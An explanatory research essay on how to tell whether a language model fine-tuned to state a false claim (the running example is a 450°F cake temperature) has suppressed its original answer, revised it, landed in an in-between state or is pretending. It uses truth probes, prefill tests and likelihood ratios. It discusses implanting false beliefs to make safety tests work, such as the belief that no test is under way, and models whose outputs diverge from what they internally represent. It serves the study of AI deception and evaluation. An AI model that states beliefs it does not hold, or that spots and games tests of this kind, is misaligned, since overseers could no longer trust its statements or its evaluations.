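# Telling suppression, belief revision and in-between belief apart in fine-tuned language models

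## Three readings of a model that asserts what it did not assert before

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an already trained language model answers. Developers use it to update a model's facts or adjust its manner, and researchers sometimes use it to make a model state something false and study the effect. It is much harder to establish what happened to the old answer than to observe the new one. The model may still hold the old answer but no longer state it (suppression), it may have changed its answer throughout (belief revision), or it may have settled into a stable mixture that neither description fits (an in-between state).

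The difference matters in practice. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, describe safety tests that depend on a model holding a false belief, for instance that no test is under way. A model that states the belief without holding it would spoil such a test. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained models to state false facts and found that those whose activations still favoured the truth gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

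### How a language model answers, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In each computation, the text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. These numbers, called the model's internal activations, exist only during that computation and carry the information that later layers use to work out the next token. Anyone who has the model's files can record them, which is one reason this research relies on open-weight models, whose developers publish those files.

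The weights are a different set of numbers that stay fixed while the model answers and determine how each layer transforms its input. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the next token in the text a little more probable. Fine-tuning continues these adjustments on a much smaller set of texts, often through a compact add-on to the weights called LoRA.

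Training only raises the probability of certain outputs. It does not look up a stored fact and overwrite it, and any change in the weights that makes those outputs more likely will do. That could be a shallow change that swaps one number for another just before the answer, or a deep change in everything the model computes about the topic. Both can produce the same answers where training rewards them.

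Assertion-level fine-tuning trains a model to state a particular claim when asked, without training it on what follows from the claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues came close to a pure case when they trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, each paired with a wrong answer. Afterwards the model gave wrong answers to new questions in the same fields. But when given the right and wrong answers as multiple-choice options, it still put more probability on the right one.

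Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains the target model on the claim's context as well as the claim itself. Another model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar texts that presuppose the claim and describe its causes and consequences. The target model then trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

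### The cake model and its test bed

One of the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted is about baking. Before fine-tuning, the model gave 350°F (about 177°C) as the standard oven temperature for a cake, and afterwards it gave 450°F (about 232°C). The example is useful because the two answers are short and incompatible, and because the temperature also matters in tasks that don't mention the claim, such as writing control code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

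The cake claim belongs to a set of 24 false facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted them one at a time, for the most part in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They sorted the facts by how plausible each would look to the model beforehand:

- Events after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's training text ends. Example: Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
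- Events before the cutoff, which contradict the training text but are easy to imagine. Example: the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods. Example: Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, which conflict with basic knowledge. Example: gravity follows an inverse cube law.

On most measures, the plausibility of the false claim, measured as the probability the untrained model gave it in a multiple-choice question, accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in how well SDF worked. For an event after the cutoff, the model usually has no original answer to suppress, so choosing between the three readings becomes pressing only in the other classes.

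Slocum and colleagues also tried system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and mechanistic editing, which rewrites selected weights directly, for comparison. In the tests of behaviour, another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each response as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out responses that it labelled ambiguous. This is sensible for measuring how often responses fit the implanted claim rather than the true one, but it may make the behaviour look more clearly divided between the two than it was, which could hide an in-between state.

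### What each reading predicts

Suppression means that the original answer is still stored and usable, and fine-tuning has only stopped the model from stating it. A suppressed cake model outputs 450°F when asked but writes 350°F into the oven code, because the code request does not trigger whatever blocks the original answer.

Suppression is possible only if a model's answers can differ from what its activations encode. *Represented but misread* (2026) documents such a difference in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, which had trouble with negated statements. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. Yet OLMo 2's answers tracked the truth only weakly, and Apertus tended to call true statements false and false ones true. Supervised fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, while the probes stayed perfectly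 accurate. In suppression, fine-tuning would do the reverse, making the answers wrong while leaving the stored information intact. The result makes suppression a credible mechanism but does not show that it happens with implanted claims.

Concealment is the special case in which the model withholds the original answer because stating it would inform the listener. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) gives the example of Joe, who has beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it to a thirsty guest. His silence does not count against his believing that the beer is there, because he has an excuse for it. A man who was physically unable to speak would also have an excuse. Fine-tuning might similarly have given the cake model something like a motive for withholding the original answer, or something like an inability to state it. The fact that the model no longer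 says 350°F is consistent with either.

Belief revision means that the trained claim has replaced the original answer in the model's speech, inference and action. The cake model gives 450°F as the baking temperature, programs the oven for 450°F and budgets for ovens that wear out at that temperature. It relies on the new answer but may still report the old one, as a person who has changed her mind usually can. In one reasoning trace from Slocum and colleagues, a Qwen3-32B model with the cake claim acknowledged that 350°F is common advice and then chose 450°F.

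*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports changes that look like belief revision. Its experiments continued a model's pretraining on text that repeated false but plausible statements. Preferences between the true and false versions often flipped abruptly from one checkpoint to another, and the shift spread across prompts, tasks and languages. But the paper defines a belief as a learned preference between competing factual alternatives, and such a preference could spread widely while the model still used the old answer in some other way.

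Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* illustrates in-between belief with an imagined white American philosophy professor named Juliet. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, sincerely concludes that all races are intellectually equal, and argues the point well. Yet her Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, a good comment from one of them surprises her more than it should, and the bias affects her grading. She is not lying when she argues for equality, and she may be aware of her bias. Some philosophers go by her considered judgement and say she believes in equality, while others go by her conduct and say she does not. Schwitzgebel holds that neither answer is quite right. She has some of the dispositions typical of believing the claim and lacks others, and an accurate description has to list which ones she has. This verdict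 rests on a disputed general theory that treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions.

In-between believing differs from being unsure. An unsure cake model might give 450°F a probability of 0.6 and 350°F a probability of 0.4 wherever the question arises. An in-between model could consistently be almost certain of 450°F in conversation and almost certain of 350°F in some practical tasks. Schwitzgebel similarly argues that no single degree of confidence describes Ellen, a student who confidently affirms that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine but correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun.

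The in-between state also differs from suppression, although both can produce a model that says one thing and does another. Under suppression, the deviation is confined to where the block operates, and without the block everything the model does would fit 350°F. In the in-between state, part of the model's reasoning depends on the trained claim of 450°F and part on 350°F, and removing a single obstacle would not make it consistent. Schwitzgebel likewise excuses a deviation that stays within a narrow range of circumstances, though he admits that no firm rule says how narrow. The gravity model of Slocum and colleagues is a plausible candidate for an in-between state. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that contained it. A defender of the suppression reading can reply that the request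 for criticism lifted the block.

A pretending model consistently acts as if the claim were true but treats it as part of a role or an instruction. Its behaviour can match belief revision in ordinary conversation and practical tasks, because playing the role well includes acting on the claim, for example by setting the oven to 450°F. Sutradhar and Roger wanted their model to treat a supplied fact like something it already knew, but they acknowledge that behavioural tests cannot show whether it does or has just learned to follow such facts. Pretence should stop when something ends the role. Slocum and colleagues found this pattern in a model that they had openly told to pretend. It scored well on direct questions but did poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

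### The tests and how to read them

According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), checking whether SDF has worked requires essentially the same techniques as checking whether an ordinary model holds a given belief. The table lists six kinds of test for the cake model and the result expected under each reading.

| Test | Suppression | Belief revision | In-between state | Pretence |
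|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe: a classifier reads the activations for each temperature claim | 350°F registers as true | 450°F registers as true | The verdict varies with wording or layer, in a repeatable way | 350°F registers as true, unless the role also alters the activations |
| Prefill: the tester writes the opening words of the answer | 350°F returns readily | The model works its way back to 450°F | The result depends on the opening | 350°F returns if the opening ends the role |
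| Paraphrase and language: the question takes an untrained form | 350°F returns as the form moves away from training | 450°F in every form | 450°F in some forms and 350°F in others, stably | 450°F wherever the role continues |
| Indirect use: a task depends on the temperature without mentioning it | 350°F | 450°F | Some tasks rely on each | 450°F |
| Relearning: further training on the old answer | 350°F returns after very few steps | 350°F takes about as long as a comparable new fact | Fast for some uses, slow for others | 350°F returns after very few steps |
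| Internal intervention: the tester alters activations or weights | Undoing one narrow change restores 350°F everywhere | Only undoing most of the fine-tuning restores 350°F | Statements and tasks respond to different changes | Switching off the role restores 350°F everywhere |

These entries are tendencies, and some are weaker than they look. The entry for pretence under the truth probe is the weakest. When Slocum and colleagues supplied a false fact through the system prompt alone, standard probes mostly classified it as true, although the same models often abandoned it under pressure. A probe that classifies 450°F as true is therefore weaker evidence against pretence than against suppression. Almost any mixed result fits the in-between column, so such a result supports that reading only if someone predicted which uses of the claim would fit belief and which would not.

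A result supports one reading over another only to the extent that it was more probable under the one than under the other. Writing P(result | reading) for the probability of the result if the reading is correct, the rule is:

odds of A against B after the result = odds before × P(result | A) ÷ P(result | B)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the result does not help distinguish the readings being compared, however striking it is. The simplest test, asking the cake model directly, is of this kind because all four readings make the answer 450°F nearly certain. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues draw the same practical lesson from two ways of training the same false fact. Models trained either way stated the fact, but they differed in how far they had come to represent it as true, so checking the statement was not enough.

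An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose the cake model writes 450°F into the oven code, and the probability of this was 0.90 under belief revision, 0.15 under suppression, 0.50 under an in-between state and 0.85 under pretence. The ratio of revision to suppression is 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6, so someone who thought the two equally likely should now favour revision by six to one. The ratio is only 1.8 against the in-between state and about 1.06 against pretence, so the test barely separates revision from pretence. If all four readings started at 25 per cent, revision would now be at 37.5 per cent, pretence at about 35, the in-between state at about 21 and suppression at about 6.

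Researchers have to estimate these probabilities from models whose condition they have some independent reason to know, such as a model openly told to pretend. The probabilities can also change with training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a supplied fact without naming the prompt as its source, and then measured nearly the same behavior. They warn that this makes the measurement harder to trust. This follows from the rule, because after such training a high score is probable whether the model believes the fact or has only learned to stop mentioning where it came from.

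Ratios from separate tests can simply be multiplied only if the results are independent under each reading. Suppose that the cake model also recommends precautions for 450°F ovens when someone asks about bakery safety, and that this result, taken alone, would again favour revision over suppression by six to one. Multiplying the two ratios would give 36 to one, but the results are probably not independent. A suppressed model could have produced the first result because training had made it bring up the number 450 on every baking topic, in which case it will very likely produce the second as well. The second ratio must therefore use probabilities that take the first result into account. If these are 0.95 under revision and 0.80 under suppression (again invented), the second test contributes a factor of about 1.2, and the combined ratio is about seven to one.

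Slocum and colleagues found that plain SDF made models bring up the implanted topic even in answers to distantly related questions, and their countermeasures reduced the effect without removing it. This tendency can raise scores on the oven-code, safety-rule and maintenance-budget tasks together. The same judge model also graded all three kinds of task, so an error in its judgement could affect all the scores. Agreement between a relearning test and an oven-code test is stronger evidence than agreement between two baking tasks, because the same problem is less likely to distort both results.

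## Linear truth probes

A truth probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that estimates whether a statement is true from the model's internal activations alone. Probes look useful for detecting suppression because fine-tuning rewards the model's outputs and puts no direct pressure on how it represents the answer. If the activations for "cakes bake at 450°F" still resembled those for ordinary falsehoods after training, that would suggest the model had kept its original answer.

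### Building a probe

The tester begins with statements that are clearly true or false and that the model very probably has the information to classify. Slocum and colleagues made 200 of them from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real entities into 14 categories such as company, artist and plant. Each statement described an entity, offered two categories and ended with one of them as the answer, so it was true only if that category was correct.

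The model then processes each statement while the tester records its activations at one layer and one token. Testers usually choose the last token, because a token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it. Slocum and colleagues used layer 35 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each statement yields a vector h, a list of 8,192 numbers in this model.

A logistic classifier turns h into a probability:

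p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid converts the total, w·h + b, into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a p of about 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Researchers call w the truth direction because it is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the closer p is to 1.

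With 8,192 weights and 200 examples, a probe can separate its training statements perfectly by accident, so the tester has to check it on topics left out of training. Slocum and colleagues confirmed that their probes also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements. Many studies report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always scores the false statement higher.

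In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. Yet between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated versions of those facts because they ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A good score on the training topic therefore does not show that the tester has chosen a suitable layer.

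The probe itself might also create the separation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and training four kinds of probe on the resulting activations. These probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements, whereas all four scored 1.0 with the real weights. The information they use must therefore come from the model's training, though the experiment doesn't show whether that information is about truth or about something that usually accompanies it.

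### History

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study image classifiers. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to truth in language models, using small neural networks as probes instead of linear classifiers. According to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), Azaria and Mitchell used activations from OPT 6.7B, an open model from Facebook, and 6,084 labelled statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with fairly high accuracy.

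Burns and colleagues had published a method in 2022 that needs no truth labels. It takes pairs made up of a statement and its negation and trains a probe whose outputs for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, keep this quantity small on average:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises the probe for assigning 0.5 to every statement, which would also satisfy that condition. The probe's accuracy often exceeded 80 per cent and was slightly higher than that of the models' own answers, which encouraged the idea that models represent truths that their outputs do not reflect.

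Marks and Tegmark, also in 2023, studied the geometry of true and false statements and used an even simpler probe, the mass-mean probe. Its direction runs from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), this probe did worse than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about as well on the larger versions.

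### A standard probe on implanted facts

For their main experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained the DBpedia14 probe on the edited model's activations and applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted fact. They turned each question into two statements, one ending in the implanted answer and one in the original answer. They counted a question as a success for the implanted fact only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

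After synthetic document fine-tuning, the probe did this for most facts. That is a stronger result than a high score for the implanted answer alone, because the original answer's score changed too. If the model had only added 450°F to the temperatures it accepts, the probe should still have classified 350°F as true.

The most egregious facts were the exception, and the cake claim is one of them. Besides the oven temperature, the implanted version included claims that professional bakers use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. The favourable result for the set as a whole therefore may not hold for the cake model.

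The same probe also classified most claims supplied only through a system prompt as true, so a "true" reading is weak evidence against pretence. The direction may track what the conversation so far supports, which a system prompt can change without changing what the model has stored. Alternatively, the model may represent the claim as true while the prompt is in place, but only weakly.

Slocum and colleagues improved the test by applying the probe after telling the model in a system prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. This reduced how often the probe classified claims as true, more so for prompted claims than for claims implanted by fine-tuning. Probing a model that has been instructed to doubt the claim is therefore more informative than probing it without that instruction.

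When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice items with ordinary chat exchanges, the probe's acceptance of implanted facts became more moderate. But it also accepted many of the same falsehoods in the original model, before anyone had implanted them, so it probably transferred poorly to chat. Without testing the original model, a researcher could have mistaken the probe's failure for evidence about belief.

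### An adversarial probe

A standard probe tests whether implanted claims resemble true statements more than false ones. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether any direction could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model chosen to save computation. The experiment also included 20 facts that they had not implanted. Each of the 60 facts formed a domain with its own true and false statements. They trained a probe at layer 15 on 59 domains, with every statement labelled according to the real world, and tested it on the remaining one.

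The procedure is adversarial because the probe is trained on implanted falsehoods labelled as false and can use any feature that sets them apart. It can do well on the held-out domain only if implanted falsehoods share a feature that genuine truths lack. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before the cutoff. This suggests that no single direction distinguishes the ones it missed from real knowledge.

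The misses are of limited help in detecting suppression, because the model usually had no original answer about post-cutoff events to suppress. The three pre-cutoff events are more relevant, but they are a small sample from one 8-billion-parameter model. Suppression is a more serious possibility for the falsehoods that the probe did pick out, but Slocum and colleagues warn that a model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim just because a probe can distinguish it.

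Their reason is that training leaves traces unrelated to whether the model accepts a claim. Synthetic documents use words in different proportions from ordinary web pages, and a probe could learn to recognise facts that came from such documents. The researchers included the 20 implanted true facts in the probe's training set to prevent this, since a probe that labelled everything synthetic as false would misclassify them. When they removed these facts, the probe caught more of the implanted falsehoods about pre-cutoff events, which shows that it can use traces of synthetic training. It still classified all the implanted falsehoods about post-cutoff events, and some of those about pre-cutoff events, as true.

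The control may not remove every such trace. To find out what an adversarial probe responds to, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many more interpretable components. Some of the features that pushed the probe towards "false" were expected, such as those for wrong geographical claims and conspiracy theories. But features for normal or conventional things pushed it towards "true". The synthetic documents contain far more words of surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have been detecting that the documents presented the claim as unexpected. That would not by itself show that the model disbelieves the claim, since a person can believe a fact and still remember that it was surprising.

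Another feature that pushed the probe towards "false" is harder to dismiss. It responds to "what if" questions, such as how long a snail would take to travel around the moon. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may represent implanted facts somewhat like hypothetical scenarios. If so, the difference the probe detected would matter, because treating a claim as a supposition is close to pretending it is true.

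### When fine-tuning moves the truth direction

A probe's direction w is fitted to the activations of a model with particular weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and nothing in the training objective keeps the truth direction fixed. For example, fine-tuning could rotate the activations at one layer while later layers adjust to undo the rotation. The model's outputs would stay exactly the same, so training would neither reward nor penalise the change, but w would no longer match the truth direction at that layer.

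Researchers measure how far the truth direction rotates during training by the cosine of the angle between the directions before and after, which is 1 if the direction has not moved and 0 if the two are at right angles. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.35, an angle of about 70 degrees, for one fine-tune of Qwen 2.5 14B that made the model broadly misaligned, and no comparable rotation for fine-tunes that gave models a persona. A probe can still work after some rotation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes transferred successfully to models trained to imitate another model.

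*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of rotation between languages that applies equally well to a model before and after fine-tuning. Each statement has three activations. In the original frame, true statements sit at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) and false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so a probe that uses only the first number separates them perfectly. In the changed frame, true statements sit at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0), so the first number no longer separates them, but the second does.

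An old probe with its threshold at zero would class all four statements in the new frame as true. Applied to a cake model, it would class 450°F as true, which looks like belief revision, but it would do the same for 350°F and every other temperature. A rotation in the other direction could make the probe class everything as false, which looks like suppression to anyone who tests only the implanted claim. In the toy example, subtracting the new average, (5, 5, 0), and rotating the result back by 90 degrees fixes the problem. This takes (4, 7, 0) to (−1, 2, 0) and then to its original position, (2, 1, 0).

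Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model avoids the outdated direction but creates a problem with the labels. If the tester includes the cake claim and labels 450°F false, training will push the probe towards any feature that classifies 450°F as false, whether or not the model treats the claim as false. *Fair Fact-Checking* used equal numbers of true and false claims and held half of them out of the fitting. A cake model, however, has only one trained claim and its paraphrases, so a probe fitted on some of them can easily classify the rest by topic.

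*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports how well probes distinguished honest from dishonest conditions in five models before and after fine-tuning. The best scores on the original models ranged from 0.725 to 0.838, and probes refitted after fine-tuning scored between 0.162 and 0.275 higher. The paper warns that the refitted probes may have picked up signatures of fine-tuning instead of a stronger representation of honesty. In four of the five models, probes trained on one set of questions scored above 0.99 on a set covering different topics. This does not fully answer the objection, because a signature that accompanies dishonest answers on every topic would transfer just as well.

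A tester can limit both errors by using two probes. The first keeps the direction and scale found in the original model and measures how far the activations have moved along that direction, a method that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* calls a fixed ruler. It doesn't detect information about truth that has rotated into a new direction, so it may miss a real change. The second is refitted on the fine-tuned model using only topics that training did not touch, as in the standard experiment by Slocum and colleagues. Its direction is up to date, and it is fitted without a label for the claim being tested. However, this method assumes that baking and the untouched topics still share a truth direction, and training on thousands of documents about baking might have changed that. If the two probes disagree about 450°F, the disagreement shows a difference between the probes and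 doesn't yet support a conclusion about the model.

### What else a probe could be detecting

Levinstein and Herrmann raised a more basic objection, which applies even to models without fine-tuning. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B, where the probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to no more than 60 per cent.

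The label-free method of Burns and colleagues did no better on these statements. Its probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest possible. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to recognise negation. At the last layer, for example, they gave affirmative statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true.

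The middle-layer results in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* show that more recent probes handle negation much better. But negation was only the easiest example of a general difficulty. Testers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that a probe could track and still score very well, such as being both true and commonly believed, being accepted by scientists, or being either true or asserted in textbooks.

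Because the synthetic documents include textbook passages, a probe that responded to "true or asserted in textbooks" would class 450°F as true after fine-tuning, whether the model had accepted the claim or had only registered that textbooks make it. A probe that responded to "commonly believed" could wrongly indicate that the old belief had survived, since a model that had fully changed its answer might still represent 350°F as the usual advice.

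Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether a probe's output reflects what the model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions, and he invests his own money based on his mistaken views. A probe can likewise be accurate by using the activations in whatever way works, but the model may use them differently or not at all.

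*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly right where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. For the cake model this means other, well-settled facts, because the implanted belief is false by design.
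- Coherence: related statements should get compatible readings. If the probe accepts 450°F, it should also accept about 232°C, reject the negation and reject 350°F as the standard temperature.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work in different subject areas, so that a probe trained on companies and plants can say something about ovens.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. Changing the representation should then change what the model does with the information, such as the temperature it writes into the oven code.

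Slocum and colleagues' standard probe does fairly well on accuracy and uniformity, since it transferred to new sets of simple statements, though it transferred less well to chat. Requiring the implanted and original answers to swap places is a modest test of coherence. The probing experiments do not test use. Testing that requires behavioural evidence or direct changes to the activations.

Uniformity is the most disputable condition. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because without it a tester could not read beliefs in areas where the right answer is unknown. They accept that a model might represent truth in a more piecemeal way, and they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that affirmative and negated statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. If a probe's result on the cake claim changes with the wording, the cause may therefore be a limit of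 the probing method. The tester should check that the probe is stable on facts that fine-tuning left alone before interpreting the variation as an in-between state.

### Why probes and answers disagree

If fine-tuning has suppressed a belief, the probe should favour the original answer while the model outputs the trained one. But probes and outputs also disagree in models that nobody has trained to state falsehoods. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Both models are early and fairly small, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the analysis is still useful because it accounts for how confident the probe and the model are.

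They divided the mismatches of interest into three types. In confabulation, the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model do well on different sets of questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, though they stressed that the label implied no intention. Cases of "deception" were rare in two of their three sets of questions. The third, a collection of true and false statements called CREAK, had a substantial number, but the probes also made many errors there.

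Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Combining a probe's probabilities with the model's outperformed the probe alone in four of six comparisons. On a set of science questions, for example, GPT-J was right 84.1 per cent of the time, the probe 88.6 per cent and the combination 90.5 per cent. Adding the model's answers should not have helped if the probe had simply been detecting the truth that the model withheld. The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it became more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets.

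A September 2026 study found much larger gaps in newer models. Ahmad and colleagues asked eight models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, to judge the same 1,500 claims true or false in eight languages. In Arabic, the verdicts of the smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, while a linear probe on its activations reached 0.871. Across the eight models, probes averaged 0.910 outside English, and the models' verdicts averaged 0.823.

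This is good evidence that a model can hold information about truth that its answers do not express. Rotating and shifting the activations to match their English counterparts made some of this information usable, raising the score of the small model's Arabic verdicts to 0.841 without changing any weights. But nobody had trained these models to withhold anything, so the most likely explanation is that the information was in a form that the final step of the computation could not use properly. Even in English, the probes scored 0.066 higher than the verdicts on average.

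A tester who finds that the probe is more accurate than the fine-tuned cake model's answers should therefore measure the same gap in the original model, with the same questions and in the same language, because only the increase can be a result of fine-tuning. Confidence also matters. If the probe gives 450°F a probability of 0.45 while the model outputs it with near certainty, the mismatch looks more like the confabulation described by Liu and colleagues than like suppression.

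### A probe that still reads "false"

Suppose the probe works on untouched facts in the fine-tuned model, handles negation and was not trained on the cake claim. Suppose also that it confidently classes 450°F as false and 350°F as true, as it did before fine-tuning, while the model confidently outputs 450°F. We would expect this result under suppression, but it would be surprising under full belief revision, so it should shift the odds towards suppression, perhaps by a lot. It also shows that fine-tuning did not erase all information distinguishing the two answers.

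A probe that recovers the original answer shows only that something correlated with that answer can be decoded, not that the model still uses it. Suppression requires the original answer to be both stored and usable. The decoded information might be left over from pretraining, in a layer that no longer affects what the model says or does about baking. It might also reflect what most people believe. A tester could check for this by including popular misconceptions among the test statements, which a probe for common belief would label true and a probe for truth would label false.

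The probe result also does not distinguish suppression from pretence or an in-between state, since either could produce the same pattern. Even if the model is suppressing a belief, the result does not show whether this amounts to concealment, because the activations could favour 350°F just as clearly with or without concealment.

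## Prefilled answers and forced continuations

A tester can use a prefill test to check fairly directly whether a model can still produce its original answer. The tester writes the first few words of an answer, and the model continues from there. If the cake model gives 450°F when it answers freely but 350°F after a different opening, it has probably retained the original answer in a usable form. This isn't certain, because an opening can also produce 350°F for reasons unrelated to what the model retained.

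### Why the opening matters

Because each token depends on everything before it, including the tokens that the model has just produced, the probability of a complete answer with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is a product:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

Fine-tuning raises these factors for the answers in the training set. If nearly all of those answers begin the same way, training mostly raises the probability of "450" after that beginning. It may have the same effect after other beginnings, but the training objective doesn't require this.

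Early words can also commit a model to a falsehood. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered yes or no in their first token over 95 per cent of the time. When that token was wrong, they usually supported it with further false claims, which they labelled as false when shown them separately. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related gap in newer models, which often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from an outside source. Adding a word that typically introduces a correction, such as "But", led them to correct some of these errors. A cake model that continues smoothly from an opening that commits it to 450°F may therefore still be able to retrieve 350°F.

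### Measuring the pull of each answer

The usual measure is the log-odds of the trained claim against the original answer. For a question q and an opening c:

L(c) = ln [P(450°F | q, c) ÷ P(350°F | q, c)]

A positive value means 450°F is more probable, a negative value means 350°F is, and 0 means they are equally probable. If a temperature takes several tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities first. The ratio removes the effect of other continuations, such as "a moderate heat", that take probability from both answers. It also doesn't show how much they take, so the tester should check that the two temperatures together have a reasonable share of the probability.

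The tester calculates L after a neutral opening that restates the question, after openings that hint at one answer or the other without naming it (for example, by mentioning a moderate oven or a very hot one), and outside the chat format. Chat models are trained on text with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Without these markers, the model continues a plain document, much as it did in pretraining, and a claim it learned only as a chat answer may not carry over. Testing outside the chat format is less demanding after synthetic document fine-tuning, which already uses plain documents.

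The table gives invented numbers for the cake model before fine-tuning and for two possible results of fine-tuning. Each cell shows the probabilities of 450°F and 350°F, followed by L.

| Opening | Before fine-tuning | Shallowly trained model | Thoroughly changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.01 and 0.90; −4.50 | 0.90 and 0.05; 2.89 | 0.90 and 0.05; 2.89 |
| Leaning towards 350°F | 0.005 and 0.95; −5.25 | 0.10 and 0.80; −2.08 | 0.60 and 0.30; 0.69 |
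| Leaning towards 450°F | 0.10 and 0.60; −1.79 | 0.95 and 0.02; 3.86 | 0.95 and 0.02; 3.86 |
| Outside the chat format | 0.02 and 0.80; −3.69 | 0.15 and 0.70; −1.54 | 0.80 and 0.10; 2.08 |

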